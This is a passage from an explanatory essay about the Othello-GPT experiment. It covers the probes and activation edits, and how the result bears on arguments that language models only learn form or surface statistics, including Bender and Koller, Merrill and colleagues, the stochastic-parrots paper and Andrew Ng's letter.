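# Othello-GPT as evidence in the debate over whether language models understand

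## The Othello experiment and its results

Large language models learn by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. Researchers disagree about what this training can produce. Some think it yields only surface statistics, meaning correlations among the symbols in a sequence that do not reflect the process that produced the sequence. The term "stochastic parrots", used for language models in a widely quoted 2021 paper, expresses a similar view. Other researchers think a model can learn to represent the situation its text describes.

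Ordinary text makes it hard to test whether a language model represents the situation described, because nobody can write down that whole situation and check the model for it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) instead trained a small GPT-type network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then searched the network for a representation of the board. A short program can compute the state of the board after every move, so the researchers could check exactly whether what they found was correct. They released the paper in October 2022 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

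The training method is called next-token prediction. A token is one item in a sequence, such as a word or part of a word in text, or a single move in Othello. The network receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's internal settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, whose meanings nobody specifies in advance. Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, has eight successive layers, each of which produces 512 of these numbers for every move of the game so far.

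A probe is a small separate classifier that receives only a model's activations and learns, from many examples with known answers, to predict some fact, such as whether a given square is empty, black or white. If it predicts well on examples held out from its training, the activations carry that information in some form. In an intervention, the researcher changes the activations in the middle of a computation so that they encode a different fact, then checks whether the output changes as the new fact would require.

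### The game and a worked position

Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, every move must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means placing a disc so that an unbroken straight line of opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal. The player then flips all the discs outflanked in any direction. Players must move if they have a legal move and forfeit the turn if they don't. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

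Li and colleagues label rows by letter and columns by number. Black starts on D4 and E5, White on D5 and E4 (official boards start from the mirror image, which makes no difference to the argument). Suppose Black opens at E3. The white disc on E4 now lies between E3 and E5, so Black flips it. White replies at D3, traps the black disc on D4 against D5, and flips that. The middle of the board now looks like this:

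| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | empty | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| **D** | empty | White | White | White | empty |
| **E** | empty | Black | Black | Black | empty |

Black has five legal moves: C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6. For example, C4 traps the white disc on D4 against the black disc on E4, and C2 traps the white disc on D3 diagonally against E4. D6 is illegal because the line of white discs next to it ends at an empty square, D2, instead of a black disc.

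At this point, Othello-GPT has received only two tokens, E3 and D3. They don't include D4 or E4, the two squares whose colours have changed, or indicate which player moved. The legal moves depend on the colours, which depend on every earlier move in order, because each flip depends on the flips before it. After two moves, a model could use a table of common replies instead of working out the colours, but after thirty, almost every game is new and wouldn't appear in a table of past games.

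If the disc on D3 is changed from white to black, C2 is no longer a legal move because it has no white disc to trap. D6 becomes legal because the white discs on D5 and D4 now lie between it and the black disc on D3. C3 loses its line through D3 but stays legal because of the diagonal through D4 to E5. A list of C2 to C6 would have two errors when scored against the altered board, since it includes C2 and omits D6. Li and colleagues scored their interventions this way. No legal game can produce the altered board, because each side always has three discs after one move each, and here Black has four.

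### Learning to make legal moves

Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. Li and colleagues gave each token random starting numbers, which contained no information about the squares' positions, such as that C4 lies below B4. They never gave the network a board, the rules or the result of a game.

The researchers trained Othello-GPT on two separate collections of games. One held about 140,000 games from human championships, four fifths of which were used for training. The other held 20 million games of random but legal play. Because the random games involve no strategy and every legal move is equally likely, the best possible prediction gives each legal move the same probability and illegal moves none. Predicting these games well therefore amounts to identifying the legal moves. In *When Generative Models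 Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) retrained a network of the same design and measured how close it came to the best possible prediction. Its error on a standard scale was 2.029, compared with a theoretical minimum of 2.011 and a score of 4.094 for a guesser that ignores the game.

Li and colleagues tested their networks on games kept out of training, checking at every step whether the move the network rated most probable was legal. That move was illegal 93.29% of the time for an untrained network, 0.01% for one trained on random games, and 5.17% for one trained on championship games.

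The large gap between the two trained networks has at least two possible causes. The random collection is more than a hundred times bigger than the championship one. A network trained on championship games also has to predict what a strong player would choose, and legality is only part of that. The experiment does not separate the effect of quantity from the effect of strategy. Most of the results people cite under the name Othello-GPT come from the random-game network, although the network trained on real human play predicted an illegal move about one time in twenty.

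Even for the random-game network, the "0.01%" figure describes only the top choice. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the released network on 1,000 fresh random games and found a legal top move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%. Just after a forfeited turn, the rate fell to 98.67%. This drop is unsurprising because the move list doesn't mark forfeits, so the network has to infer from the position that one player has moved twice in a row. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability that the network assigns to illegal moves. It stays low for most of the game but grows with the move number, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

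One deflationary explanation of the low error rate is that the network memorised its training games. There are far too many possible games for memorisation to work in general, but Li and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They trained the network again on a new set of 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, yet the error rate was still only 0.02%. None of the test sequences had appeared in the network's training data, so it could not have memorised them.

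This is good evidence against rote recall of whole games, but somewhat weaker evidence for anything more specific. Li and colleagues point out that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so training may have included some positions from the missing quarter, reached by another route. They answer that the network receives only moves, so it could not have matched one board to another without first computing it. The move C5 is also absent only as an opening, and the network had plenty of practice with it later in the game. The network could still have passed the test by relying on habits broader than a memorised game but narrower than a full record of the board.

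### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues therefore turned to probes. For each of the 64 squares they trained a classifier to choose between black, white and empty, given the activations after a certain layer. They used two types. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the activations and picks the answer with the highest total. A two-layer probe is a small neural network of its own, which can combine the activations in more complicated ways. A constant answer of "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The lowest error rates across the eight layers were these:

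| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Probes on the untrained network do much better than the constant guess because its random settings scramble the incoming moves without destroying them, so a probe can still recover a good deal about which squares the players have used. The important comparison is therefore between the untrained and trained networks. Training the network improves linear probes only slightly, but it reduces the error of two-layer probes from about 26% to 1.7%.

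A two-layer probe is itself a neural network, so a sceptic can object that the probe, not the network it reads, may have computed the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry. The untrained row answers most of it. When the same probe is trained on the same kind of examples from an untrained network, which only scrambles the moves, it hardly beats the linear probe. Whatever it reads in the trained network is therefore mostly there because of the training. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) weakened the objection further. It found that a linear probe suffices if the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, instead of black and white.

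An accuracy near 80%, as in the linear column, is no evidence that the network has computed a single flip, and flips are the hard part of the problem. Garg calculated how accurate a record of the board would be if it tracked who placed each disc but ignored every flip. In the worked position, such a record is wrong only about D4 and E4. Its errors accumulate as a game goes on (Brodjian and colleagues count an average of 2.2 flipped discs per move), but over whole games it is still right about 80% of squares. Garg's linear probe for black and white reached 74%. The two-layer probes did better than the record. Garg's, which had only about 4,700 training positions per square, reached 89%, and the one that Li and colleagues trained on far more data reached 98.3%.

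### Changing the board

An accurate probe does not establish that Othello-GPT uses the board information to predict moves. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that nothing later in the network uses. If the board information were leftover in this sense, the network would have to predict legal moves in some other way, and the probe results would reveal little about how it does so.

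To test whether the network uses the board state that the probe detects, Li and colleagues took a partial game, picked one square and chose a new state for it. Starting at the fourth layer, they adjusted the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe's output for that square matched the new state. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activations from earlier in the game and tend to restore the original state. Then they let the network finish its prediction. If the altered board had seven legal moves, for example, they took the seven most probable predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out.

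The researchers ran 1,000 cases in which legal play could reach the altered board and 1,000 in which it could not. Measured against the altered boards, the network's predictions for the reachable cases averaged 0.12 errors per case with the intervention and 2.68 without it. For the unreachable cases, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The two lists being compared always have the same length, so every wrong inclusion comes with an omission, and any case with an error has at least two. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94% of the reachable cases had no errors.

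The unreachable boards are the harder test for the surface-statistics explanation. No sequence of moves leads to such a board, so correlations between sequences and their usual continuations can't supply the right answer. The later layers still produced the legal moves, and the most natural reading is that they take the colours of the squares from the edited activations. The experiment doesn't show how they get from colours to moves, or whether they use one general procedure or many small ones.

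Li and colleagues also used the editing technique to find which squares matter to a given prediction. They changed the state of one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal: the squares holding the discs the move would trap and the disc at the far end of the row. For the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about how experts choose moves. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss relevant squares when a move traps discs along two lines, because breaking one line leaves the move legal and its probability barely changes. C3 in the worked position is such a move, so the method would show D3 as unimportant to it.

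Other groups have since repeated the main result. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained the same architecture on 20 million games, changed its predictions by editing the board, and described the original finding as robust. Brodjian and colleagues scored their edits from −1, if the prediction fit the original board, to +1, if it fit the altered one. Using Li and colleagues' method on standard Othello, they raised the score from −0.93 to +0.84 for reachable boards and to +0.82 for unreachable ones.

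They then simplified the rules, and the results were less encouraging. In one variant no discs are flipped and every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so a square's position alone fixes its colour. Probes read that board perfectly, even from an untrained network, but editing it did not change the model's predictions. This is easy to explain, because no prediction in that game requires tracking colour separately from position. In another variant, also without flips, a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour. Colour does decide which moves are legal in this game, and probes still read the board almost perfectly, but edits made through the probes failed again. When Brodjian and colleagues kept this placement rule and restored the flips, the same edits had a partial effect at best.

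Their tentative explanation is that a network keeps whatever summary of the past is enough for prediction. Under the complicated rules of standard Othello, few sufficient summaries are simpler than the board itself, while easier rules allow shortcuts. If that is right, the original experiment's success was partly due to the choice of game. Accurate probes alone would then have been weak evidence, and most of the evidence comes from the interventions.

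### What the paper concluded

Li and colleagues drew a narrower conclusion than many later writers have drawn from their work. They wrote that their experiments provide evidence that Othello-GPT maintains a representation of the board and uses it to produce the sequences it was trained on. They presented the board as the "world" of this one task, and did not claim to have shown that the text-trained large language models that started the dispute contain anything similar.

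"Emergent World Representations", the paper that introduced Othello-GPT, leaves open whether its findings extend to natural language and suggests some intermediate steps. One is to check whether language models whose training text happens to include game transcripts contain a similar record of the board. Another is to generate simple English sentences by program from a known artificial world, which would be closer to natural language but keep the exact answer key of the Othello experiment. For richer language tasks, the paper only raises the question of whether researchers would find meaningful representations of a world at all.

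The first author, Kenneth Li, wrote a companion essay for a general audience, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). It tells the story of a crow that overhears games of Othello and starts to call out legal moves, and Li expressly makes no comment on whether the crow understands them. He also explained why natural text is harder to study than Othello. In Othello, the researchers knew in advance what there was to represent, since the board has 64 squares with three possible states each and the rules are fixed. The board also contains everything about the past that matters for predicting the next move. For a model trained on natural text, people can specify only a small fraction of the world that the text describes, and they can probe only for facts that someone has thought to write down.

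## The view that language models only manipulate form

The suspicion behind the Othello experiment is that a model may only seem to perform well because it has memorised a long list of correlations. Li and colleagues find this "common theme" in a philosophical argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller and a mathematical one by William Merrill and others. They also cite the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper for the trouble such correlations can cause when a model processes unfamiliar data.

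The papers make three separate claims. Bender and Koller's claim is about what meaning is and whether a system could learn it from text alone. The parrot passage is about what lies behind the text that a model generates. The surface-statistics hypothesis is about what a network computes to make a prediction. Li and colleagues designed their experiment to test only this last claim.

### Meaning, intent and the octopus

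In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, the computational linguists Bender and Koller define "form" as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, sounds or the bytes of a text file. They define "meaning" as a relation between forms and something outside language, the speaker's communicative intent. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone uses e to convey. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. If one person asks another to open the window, the intent concerns an actual window, and the listener infers that intent from the words and from what both people can see and already know.

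Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents behind them. A language model in training receives only the expressions, so they conclude that it can't learn the relation, however much text it gets. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this conclusion as a claim about what such models can't do by their nature, so it would also apply to a larger model of the same kind.

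Bender and Koller's best-known argument is a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can never see the islands, but it excels at detecting statistical patterns, and after listening for a long time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

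At first O's replies pass as B's, because much of the conversation is small talk and O has heard plenty of it. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends B the instructions and asks how well it works. O can't build one and doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it can send back the kind of praise B used to offer for A's inventions, and A may be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks for help making a weapon. O has no stock reply that fits, and useful advice would require knowing something about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller say A would discover the deception at this point.

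The story supports two conclusions of unequal strength. The first is a prediction about behaviour, that a system trained on form will reveal its lack of understanding when a situation is new enough. This prediction has held up poorly for language models. Current chatbots, trained on far more text than two islanders could exchange, readily suggest ways of fending off a bear. In the section on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts and colleagues had already suggested that scepticism about future models might be premature. They knew of no definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language, though they did not find it obvious that the models could.

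Bender and Koller's other conclusion is that A supplies the meaning of O's messages, and it doesn't depend on O being caught. O's praise for the catapult pleases A, but O had no opinion of the catapult to convey. Bender and Koller can likewise say that the reader supplies the meaning of a chatbot's advice about bears, however good the advice is.

Suppose instead that the islanders use the cable only to call out moves in games of Othello. O is then in much the same position as the crow in Kenneth Li's essay, and the experiment suggests that O could take over B's side without making an illegal move. Nothing like the bear attack can arise, because the same few rules cover every position. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning doesn't predict whether O would have a record of the board in its head. The main Othello-GPT network was trained on random games, which contain no communicative intent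 to recover because a program picked the moves. A network that recovered the board from such games therefore hasn't recovered meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, so the result doesn't contradict their central claim.

### Is the board only more form?

Bender and Koller could go further and reply that a board inferred from moves is still structure in the form, and this reply has some merit. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which treats Othello-GPT as a case of a learned internal model, specifies what connects a move token to the game. One part of the connection is a convention that assigns each token to a square, and another is the fixed rule for updating the board. The network receives neither, so it has to infer all the structure from regularities in the move lists.

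If someone consistently replaced D3 and the other 59 square names in the training games with the names of 60 wildflowers, the network would learn the same internal record, because Li and colleagues gave each token random starting numbers. Nothing in that record would make it about discs on a board any more than about an arrangement of flowers with the same structure. People who know which name stands for which square make the connection to an actual game.

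The reply is right to deny that Othello-GPT has learned anyone's intent, but it uses "form" more broadly than the definition on which the original argument depends. Bender and Koller define form as what is observable, and the colour of D4 appears nowhere in a list of moves. To call the colour "structure in the form", one has to count as form everything that a system can work out from the observable sequence. On that wider definition, a model that read a detective story and kept track of who was in which room would also have learned only form. The claim that models learn only form would then rule out very little, and the dispute would be about whether to call such a record meaning.

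Bender and Koller also recognise a second kind of meaning, the standing meaning that an expression has by convention, regardless of who uses it or why. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* likewise separates linguistic meaning from speaker meaning. For a list of Othello moves, the obvious candidate for standing meaning is the position that the moves produce. Othello-GPT, trained only on form, computes something very close to that position, up to a renaming of the squares.

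Othello-GPT is some evidence against the conclusion of another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments. They imagine a model trained on the source code of a huge collection of computer programs, with no examples of their output. They thought it could not learn to run a program, since source code by itself doesn't indicate how to interpret it. An Othello transcript is rather like such code, because it is a list of instructions that each change the board. Othello-GPT learned to compute the resulting board even though it never appears in the transcript.

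This is probably because a sequence of Othello moves reveals more about the effects of those moves than ordinary code reveals about its results. A player may make a move only if the board allows it, so every later move reveals something about the effect of the earlier ones. Code still reveals some information about its results, and a year after Bender and Koller's paper, another group asked how much a learner could do with it.

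### What Merrill and colleagues proved

Programmers often write tests called assertions into their code, such as a line asserting that x equals 3 right after a line that sets x to 3. Because programmers expect these assertions to hold, a reader who knew nothing about the language could work out from many such lines what setting a variable does. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* whether assertions could be enough to learn a whole language.

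"Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form" (Merrill et al., 2021) models a language as a set of strings in which each valid expression e has a value v(e, c) in a context c, where the context is the text on either side of e. The learner may ask an oracle whether any two expressions e and e′ have the same value in context c, and the oracle always answers correctly. This setup is meant to be generous to the learner, since real text contains only a limited and untidy sample of assertions.

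The learner has two parts. An emulator μ takes one expression, asks the oracle a finite number of questions and produces a representation of it. A comparer δ, which has no access to the oracle, then receives two representations and a context. The learner emulates a class of languages if, for every language in the class, every context c and all expressions e and e′ that are valid there,

v(e, c) = v(e′, c) if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′), c) answers yes.

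Merrill and colleagues' positive theorem covers "strongly transparent" languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Arithmetic is an example, since 2+6 is 8 in any sum. Given an expression e, the emulator goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, uses assertions to check whether each has the same value as e, and stores the position of the first that does. The search always ends, because e itself is somewhere on the list. Two expressions receive the same position exactly when they have the same value, so in these languages form plus assertions is enough to determine which expressions are equivalent.

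The negative theorem concerns a family of small languages based on Python. Each contains a hidden quantity M, which is either a whole number or infinity. The function leq() returns True if a number n, given in the context, is less than M. The learner has to represent leq() and True well enough to tell in which contexts they have the same value.

If M is infinite, they always agree. But the emulator can test only finitely many values of n. Suppose the largest it tests is 1,000. If M were 1,001, the oracle would give the same answers as if M were infinite, so the emulator would produce the same representations. Yet in a context where n is 1,001, leq() is True if M is infinite and False if M is 1,001. The comparer receives identical input in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong. The same problem arises however many values the emulator tests, because M can always be just above the largest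 of them.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. There are infinitely many candidate languages and no upper limit on n. The learner must be right in every context. Values depend only on the surrounding text, whereas the truth of an English sentence often depends on the state of the world. If n has a maximum, the difficulty disappears, because a learner could find M by repeatedly halving the range, as Merrill and colleagues point out. For a maximum of a million, this takes about twenty questions. They write that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they think a similar result is likely to hold there.

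The theorem also probably doesn't identify a limit specific to form. Merrill and colleagues observe that it would still hold if the oracle could reveal what speakers intend. A person who could learn about M only by asking a finite number of such questions would face the same limit as the machine, because a finite number of answers can't settle an infinite number of possibilities.

Othello has no such hidden quantity. A game lasts at most 60 moves under fixed rules, so the number of possible games is finite, and a table could in principle list the board for every one, though not on any real computer. The tests of Othello-GPT also allowed a few errors. The negative theorem therefore doesn't apply to the network, so the Othello-GPT result doesn't contradict it.

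The positive theorem comes closer to describing the Othello-GPT result. Two move lists that lead to the same board, with the same player to move, have the same legal continuations. In a large enough collection of random games, the moves that follow the two lists will show the same pattern, which is indirect evidence that the lists are equivalent. The transcripts contain something like the assertions in Merrill and colleagues' model, although nobody put them there on purpose. The Othello result is a problem only for someone who cites the negative theorem as a general proof that no system can recover semantics from form.

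### The passage on stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Most of the paper is about the risks of building ever larger language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from uncurated web text. The phrase appears near the end, in a discussion of why people find machine-written text coherent. The paper's example is a passage in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answers questions about the Russian mercenary company Wagner with a fluent, detailed biography of its leader.

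Bender and colleagues argue that human communication is a joint activity in which speakers share common ground, know that they share it, and keep track of each other's beliefs and intentions. Even when reading a stranger's words, people build a partial picture of who wrote them and why. Readers habitually do the same with a model's text, although no person wrote it. If one party to an exchange has no meaning to convey, the other's sense of having understood it is an illusion.

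"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that no communicative intent lies behind a language model's text, and that the text isn't grounded in "any model of the world" or in a picture of what its reader is thinking. This is the part of its argument that bears most directly on Othello-GPT. The paper says the text "can't have been" grounded in these things, because training never involves sharing thoughts with someone else, which a machine cannot do anyway. It also describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

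The reason they give supports some of these denials better than others. If a system has never shared a thought with a listener, that is some reason to doubt that it has communicative intents or a picture of its reader, but no reason to doubt that it has a model of the world. If a sequence contains enough information, a system might reconstruct the situation behind it without wanting to tell anybody anything. Othello-GPT seems to do this, since it shares no thoughts but its predictions follow an internal record of the board.

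Othello-GPT fits Bender and colleagues' definition of a language model as a system trained to predict strings, that is, to estimate how likely a token is given the tokens around it. They also write that the text "can't have been" grounded in a world model. This is a claim about what this kind of training can produce, so a single clear counterexample is enough to refute it. If the board counts as a world, Othello-GPT is such a counterexample. But the passage is about human language and the world that people talk about. Someone who reads "the world" that way can accept everything in the Othello experiment and still deny that GPT-3's account of Wagner rested on any model of Russia. The experiment removes the argument that such a model is impossible in principle, but leaves open whether GPT-3 had one.

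People have long used the phrase "stochastic parrot" independently of the paper, and two of the paper's co-authors wrote about it again in 2026, Margaret Mitchell in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* and Bender in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. That October, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) drew on Mitchell's essay in *🎯🦜*, which reads the original passage sentence by sentence. He treats "any model of the world" as a different claim from the one about intent. He accepts that a language model's text is grounded in a model of its own world, a closed system made of its training text and internal rules, but denies that the text refers to our world. In his view, it reflects how people speak, along with their biases and omissions. He argues that even a chatbot that looks up whether a train has left is only responding to more text.

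Othello can fairly be described as a closed world with its own rules, so the experiment does not refute Salvaggio's version of the claim. Nor does it undermine his working definition of a stochastic parrot as a system that produces fluent text with no informed intention and no accountability. He admits that this definition may be narrower or more permissive than what Bender and colleagues meant, but accountability does matter in their 2021 paper. In a footnote, they propose asking whether a system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces, as one way to distinguish real communicative intent from control over only topic or style. Facts about a network's activations could not settle whether the system or the organisation is accountable.

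### Surface statistics

The surface-statistics hypothesis is that a model relies only on correlations, a claim much more open to refutation. Some evidence supported it. Bender and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding, and they take the results as proof that the models had exploited those cues instead of understanding the language.

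In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) discusses a closely related view, that language models work entirely by memorisation and "stochastic table look-up". The alternative is that they use internal stand-ins for features of their situation, as a traveller uses a map. Yetman offers four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature. They are met if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it holds up when circumstances vary a little.

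The last condition rules out many cases. For example, a street map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but the map doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to find their way.

Li and colleagues found that editing the board information in Othello-GPT's activations changed its predictions in an orderly way, which should not happen if the network relied only on surface statistics. The probes bear on Yetman's condition about information, and the edits bear on those about exploitation and mechanism. The network also predicted legal moves almost perfectly in games it had never seen, which is good evidence of robustness. The result therefore contradicts the surface-statistics hypothesis, at least for this network and this game.

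That verdict does not automatically carry over to the other claims, though it is easy to assume that it does. Andrew Ng's letter *Does AI Understand the World*, for instance, contrasts building a world model with blindly parroting words, as if a model must do one or the other. Yetman is more cautious. He argues that representations drive some of what language models do, but he takes no position on whether they represent features of the wider world or only features of text, or on whether having them amounts to understanding. A defender of Bender and Koller could therefore agree with him about representation without conceding anything.

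### A denial on other grounds

Some people deny that language models have world models for reasons unrelated to meaning or intent. In *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality* (December 2026), the computational psychologist Elan Barenholtz holds that neither language models nor human brains contain a model of the world. He accepts that the Othello network "turns out to encode the state of the board", but he disputes the conclusion that many researchers draw from such findings.

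Barenholtz argues that the brain's job is to produce useful behaviour, and that representing things has no value in itself. He is replying to neuroscientists who have found cells that respond to edges, or to photographs of a particular film star, and have taken them to be parts of an inner model. If the senses already supply enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could use that information directly to guide action and would not need to reconstruct the world. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks: "the world is its own best model". For Barenholtz, a language model shows how this can work, because it produces one word at a time and feeds each back in to produce the next, with no inner picture.

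This argument is a good warning against inferring too much from probes alone, but it explains Othello-GPT less well. The network receives the whole list of moves at every step, so it could in principle predict legal replies directly from the moves, without representing the board. The success of the edits in standard Othello suggests that it uses a representation of the board instead.

Barenholtz's position fits the simplified games of Brodjian and colleagues better, since the failed edits there would be expected if the network had learned a more direct method. Barenholtz could also stress the word "stores" in the summary printed above his essay, which says that a language model "stores no facts, no model of the world". Othello-GPT doesn't store the board of any particular game in its trained settings but computes it from the moves each time. A critic who objects only to a stored picture can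 accept that.

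## The view that the Othello result refutes the parrot description

The Othello result contradicts the surface-statistics hypothesis for one network and one game. Many people who cite it go further and conclude that language models in general are not stochastic parrots, and some add that the models understand the world. This broader argument grew out of a popular essay published three months after the paper, and its most quoted version is in a letter by a well-known AI researcher.

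### The crow and the birdseed

Kenneth Li published the essay in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, in January 2023. He credits its crow parable to his co-author Martin Wattenberg.

Two friends play Othello by an open window, saying nothing but their moves. A crow outside can hear them but can't see the board. After many games it starts calling out moves, and nearly all of them are legal. The players can't tell whether the crow has merely picked up habits, such as which openings are common, or is following the state of play. Then one of the friends cleans the windowsill and finds two kinds of birdseed laid out in a grid that matches their last game. During the next game, the crow nudges another seed after each move and looks over the grid, especially the parts that affect whether a move is legal. The friend distracts the crow and rearranges some seeds. When the crow looks back, it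 calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

Each part of the story has a counterpart in the experiment:

| In the parable | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| The crow hears moves but never sees the board | The network receives only lists of moves |
| Its calls are almost always legal | The network's top prediction is almost always legal |
| The seeds match the game | Probes read the board from the activations |
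| The crow studies the seeds that affect legality | Edits to single squares reveal which ones a prediction depends on |
| The friend moves the seeds and the crow's call changes to match | Researchers edit the activations and the predictions change to match |

The parable makes the experiment's evidence look more direct than it was. Anyone who looks at the windowsill can see the seeds, whereas Li and his co-authors had to train probes on the correct answers before they could see anything. A sceptic can therefore suspect that the probes computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the model. Nobody could suspect the players in the parable of working out the board themselves and projecting it onto the seeds.

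Li's essay also describes evidence about how the network represents the layout of the board. He took the list of numbers that each square's probe had learned, reduced the 64 lists to points in three dimensions, and drew lines between neighbouring squares. For the trained network, the lines formed a curved sheet that he compares to a cloth draped over a ball. Probes of an untrained network produced no such shape. Nobody had told the network which squares were neighbours, so it had apparently inferred something about their arrangement from the games.

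Li thinks it fair to conclude that the crow relies on more than surface statistics, because it has formed a model of the game that people can read and use to steer the crow. He adds that it may not know what makes a move good, what it means to play a game, or that one friend once played badly on purpose to cheer up the other. He declines to say whether the crow "understands" what it hears or is intelligent.

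The essay is also bolder than the paper in what it suggests about large language models. In the paper's abstract, Li and colleagues report "an emergent nonlinear internal representation of the board state". In the essay, Li asks about large language models in the title, says that the crow stands for one, and says in his closing discussion that "these language models" are developing world models. Othello-GPT is a small network that has never processed a sentence. Li does list real language models among the essay's open questions, but a reader could easily think the essay had answered the question in its title.

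### Andrew Ng's argument

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, discussed the result in *Does AI Understand the World*, an August 2023 letter in The Batch, the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI. He writes that there is no widely agreed scientific test for whether a system really understands or only appears to, so he regards the question as one for philosophy. He is nevertheless comfortable saying that large language models understand the world "to some extent", and he calls the Othello work "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models".

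Ng leaves some of his steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Othello-GPT received only sequences of moves. Nobody told it the rules, or that the moves took place on an eight-by-eight board.
2. After training, its activations captured the current position and the legal moves.
3. It therefore made its predictions by building a world model, and did not just mimic the statistics of its training data as a stochastic parrot would.
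4. Large language models trained on human text also build world models.
5. A system with a sufficiently complex model of the world understands the world to some extent.
6. Large language models therefore understand the world to some extent.

The first two premises describe the experiment fairly. The third needs more support, because Ng mentions only what the activations appeared to capture. He could have cited the editing experiments, which largely provide that support. He also says the network discovered "a specific set of rules", which the edits did not establish.

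Ng says he has "little doubt" that the Othello result extends to models trained on human text. As an example, he notes that a language model trained further only on English instructions paired with good responses also becomes able to follow instructions in other languages. He finds such behaviour very hard to explain unless the model understands the world.

The example does count against the crudest picture of a parrot, since correlations among English words alone would not help with a request in Turkish. But a less ambitious explanation is that a model that has already processed text in many languages may represent a request for a summary in much the same way in any of them, so further training on English requests would change how it treats requests in general. Such a representation is more abstract than any particular string of words, but it could represent what people do with texts and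 include little about the world that the texts describe. The evidence also differs in kind from the Othello evidence, because Ng infers understanding directly from behaviour, while Li and his co-authors compared the inside of a network with a board they could compute exactly.

Ng doesn't argue for the premise that a good enough world model amounts to understanding. He discusses an objection to machine understanding, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980. In Ng's version, an English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room and translates Chinese notes by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. Searle held that a computer is like this person and only appears to understand. Ng gives a common answer, the Systems Reply, which holds that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even if no part of it does. He adds that no single neuron in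 his brain understands machine learning, though he hopes that all of them together do. If the reply works, it removes one reason to deny that a computer could understand, but it gives no reason to think that a system with a world model does.

Ng also reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recently agreed in conversation that large language models understand the world. In the letter, Ng doesn't give Hinton's reasons or link their agreement to Othello. Hinton's support therefore lends authority to the conclusion, but it isn't evidence that he accepted the Othello argument.

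Five days after the letter appeared, the newsletter TLDR AI (2023) summarised it. The summary includes the phrase "to an extent" but omits Ng's warning that no test for understanding exists. It also refers to "LLMs like Othello-GPT". Calling Othello-GPT an LLM hides the most doubtful step in the argument, the inference from a model trained on game moves to models trained on human text.

### How the claim spread

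The same widening had already begun on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. In January 2023 a user called gjm posted a summary of the paper under the title *Large language models learn to represent the world*. In the text, gjm is more careful, claiming only that a small network seems to have built an internal model of the board's state, and admits having no answer to one objection.

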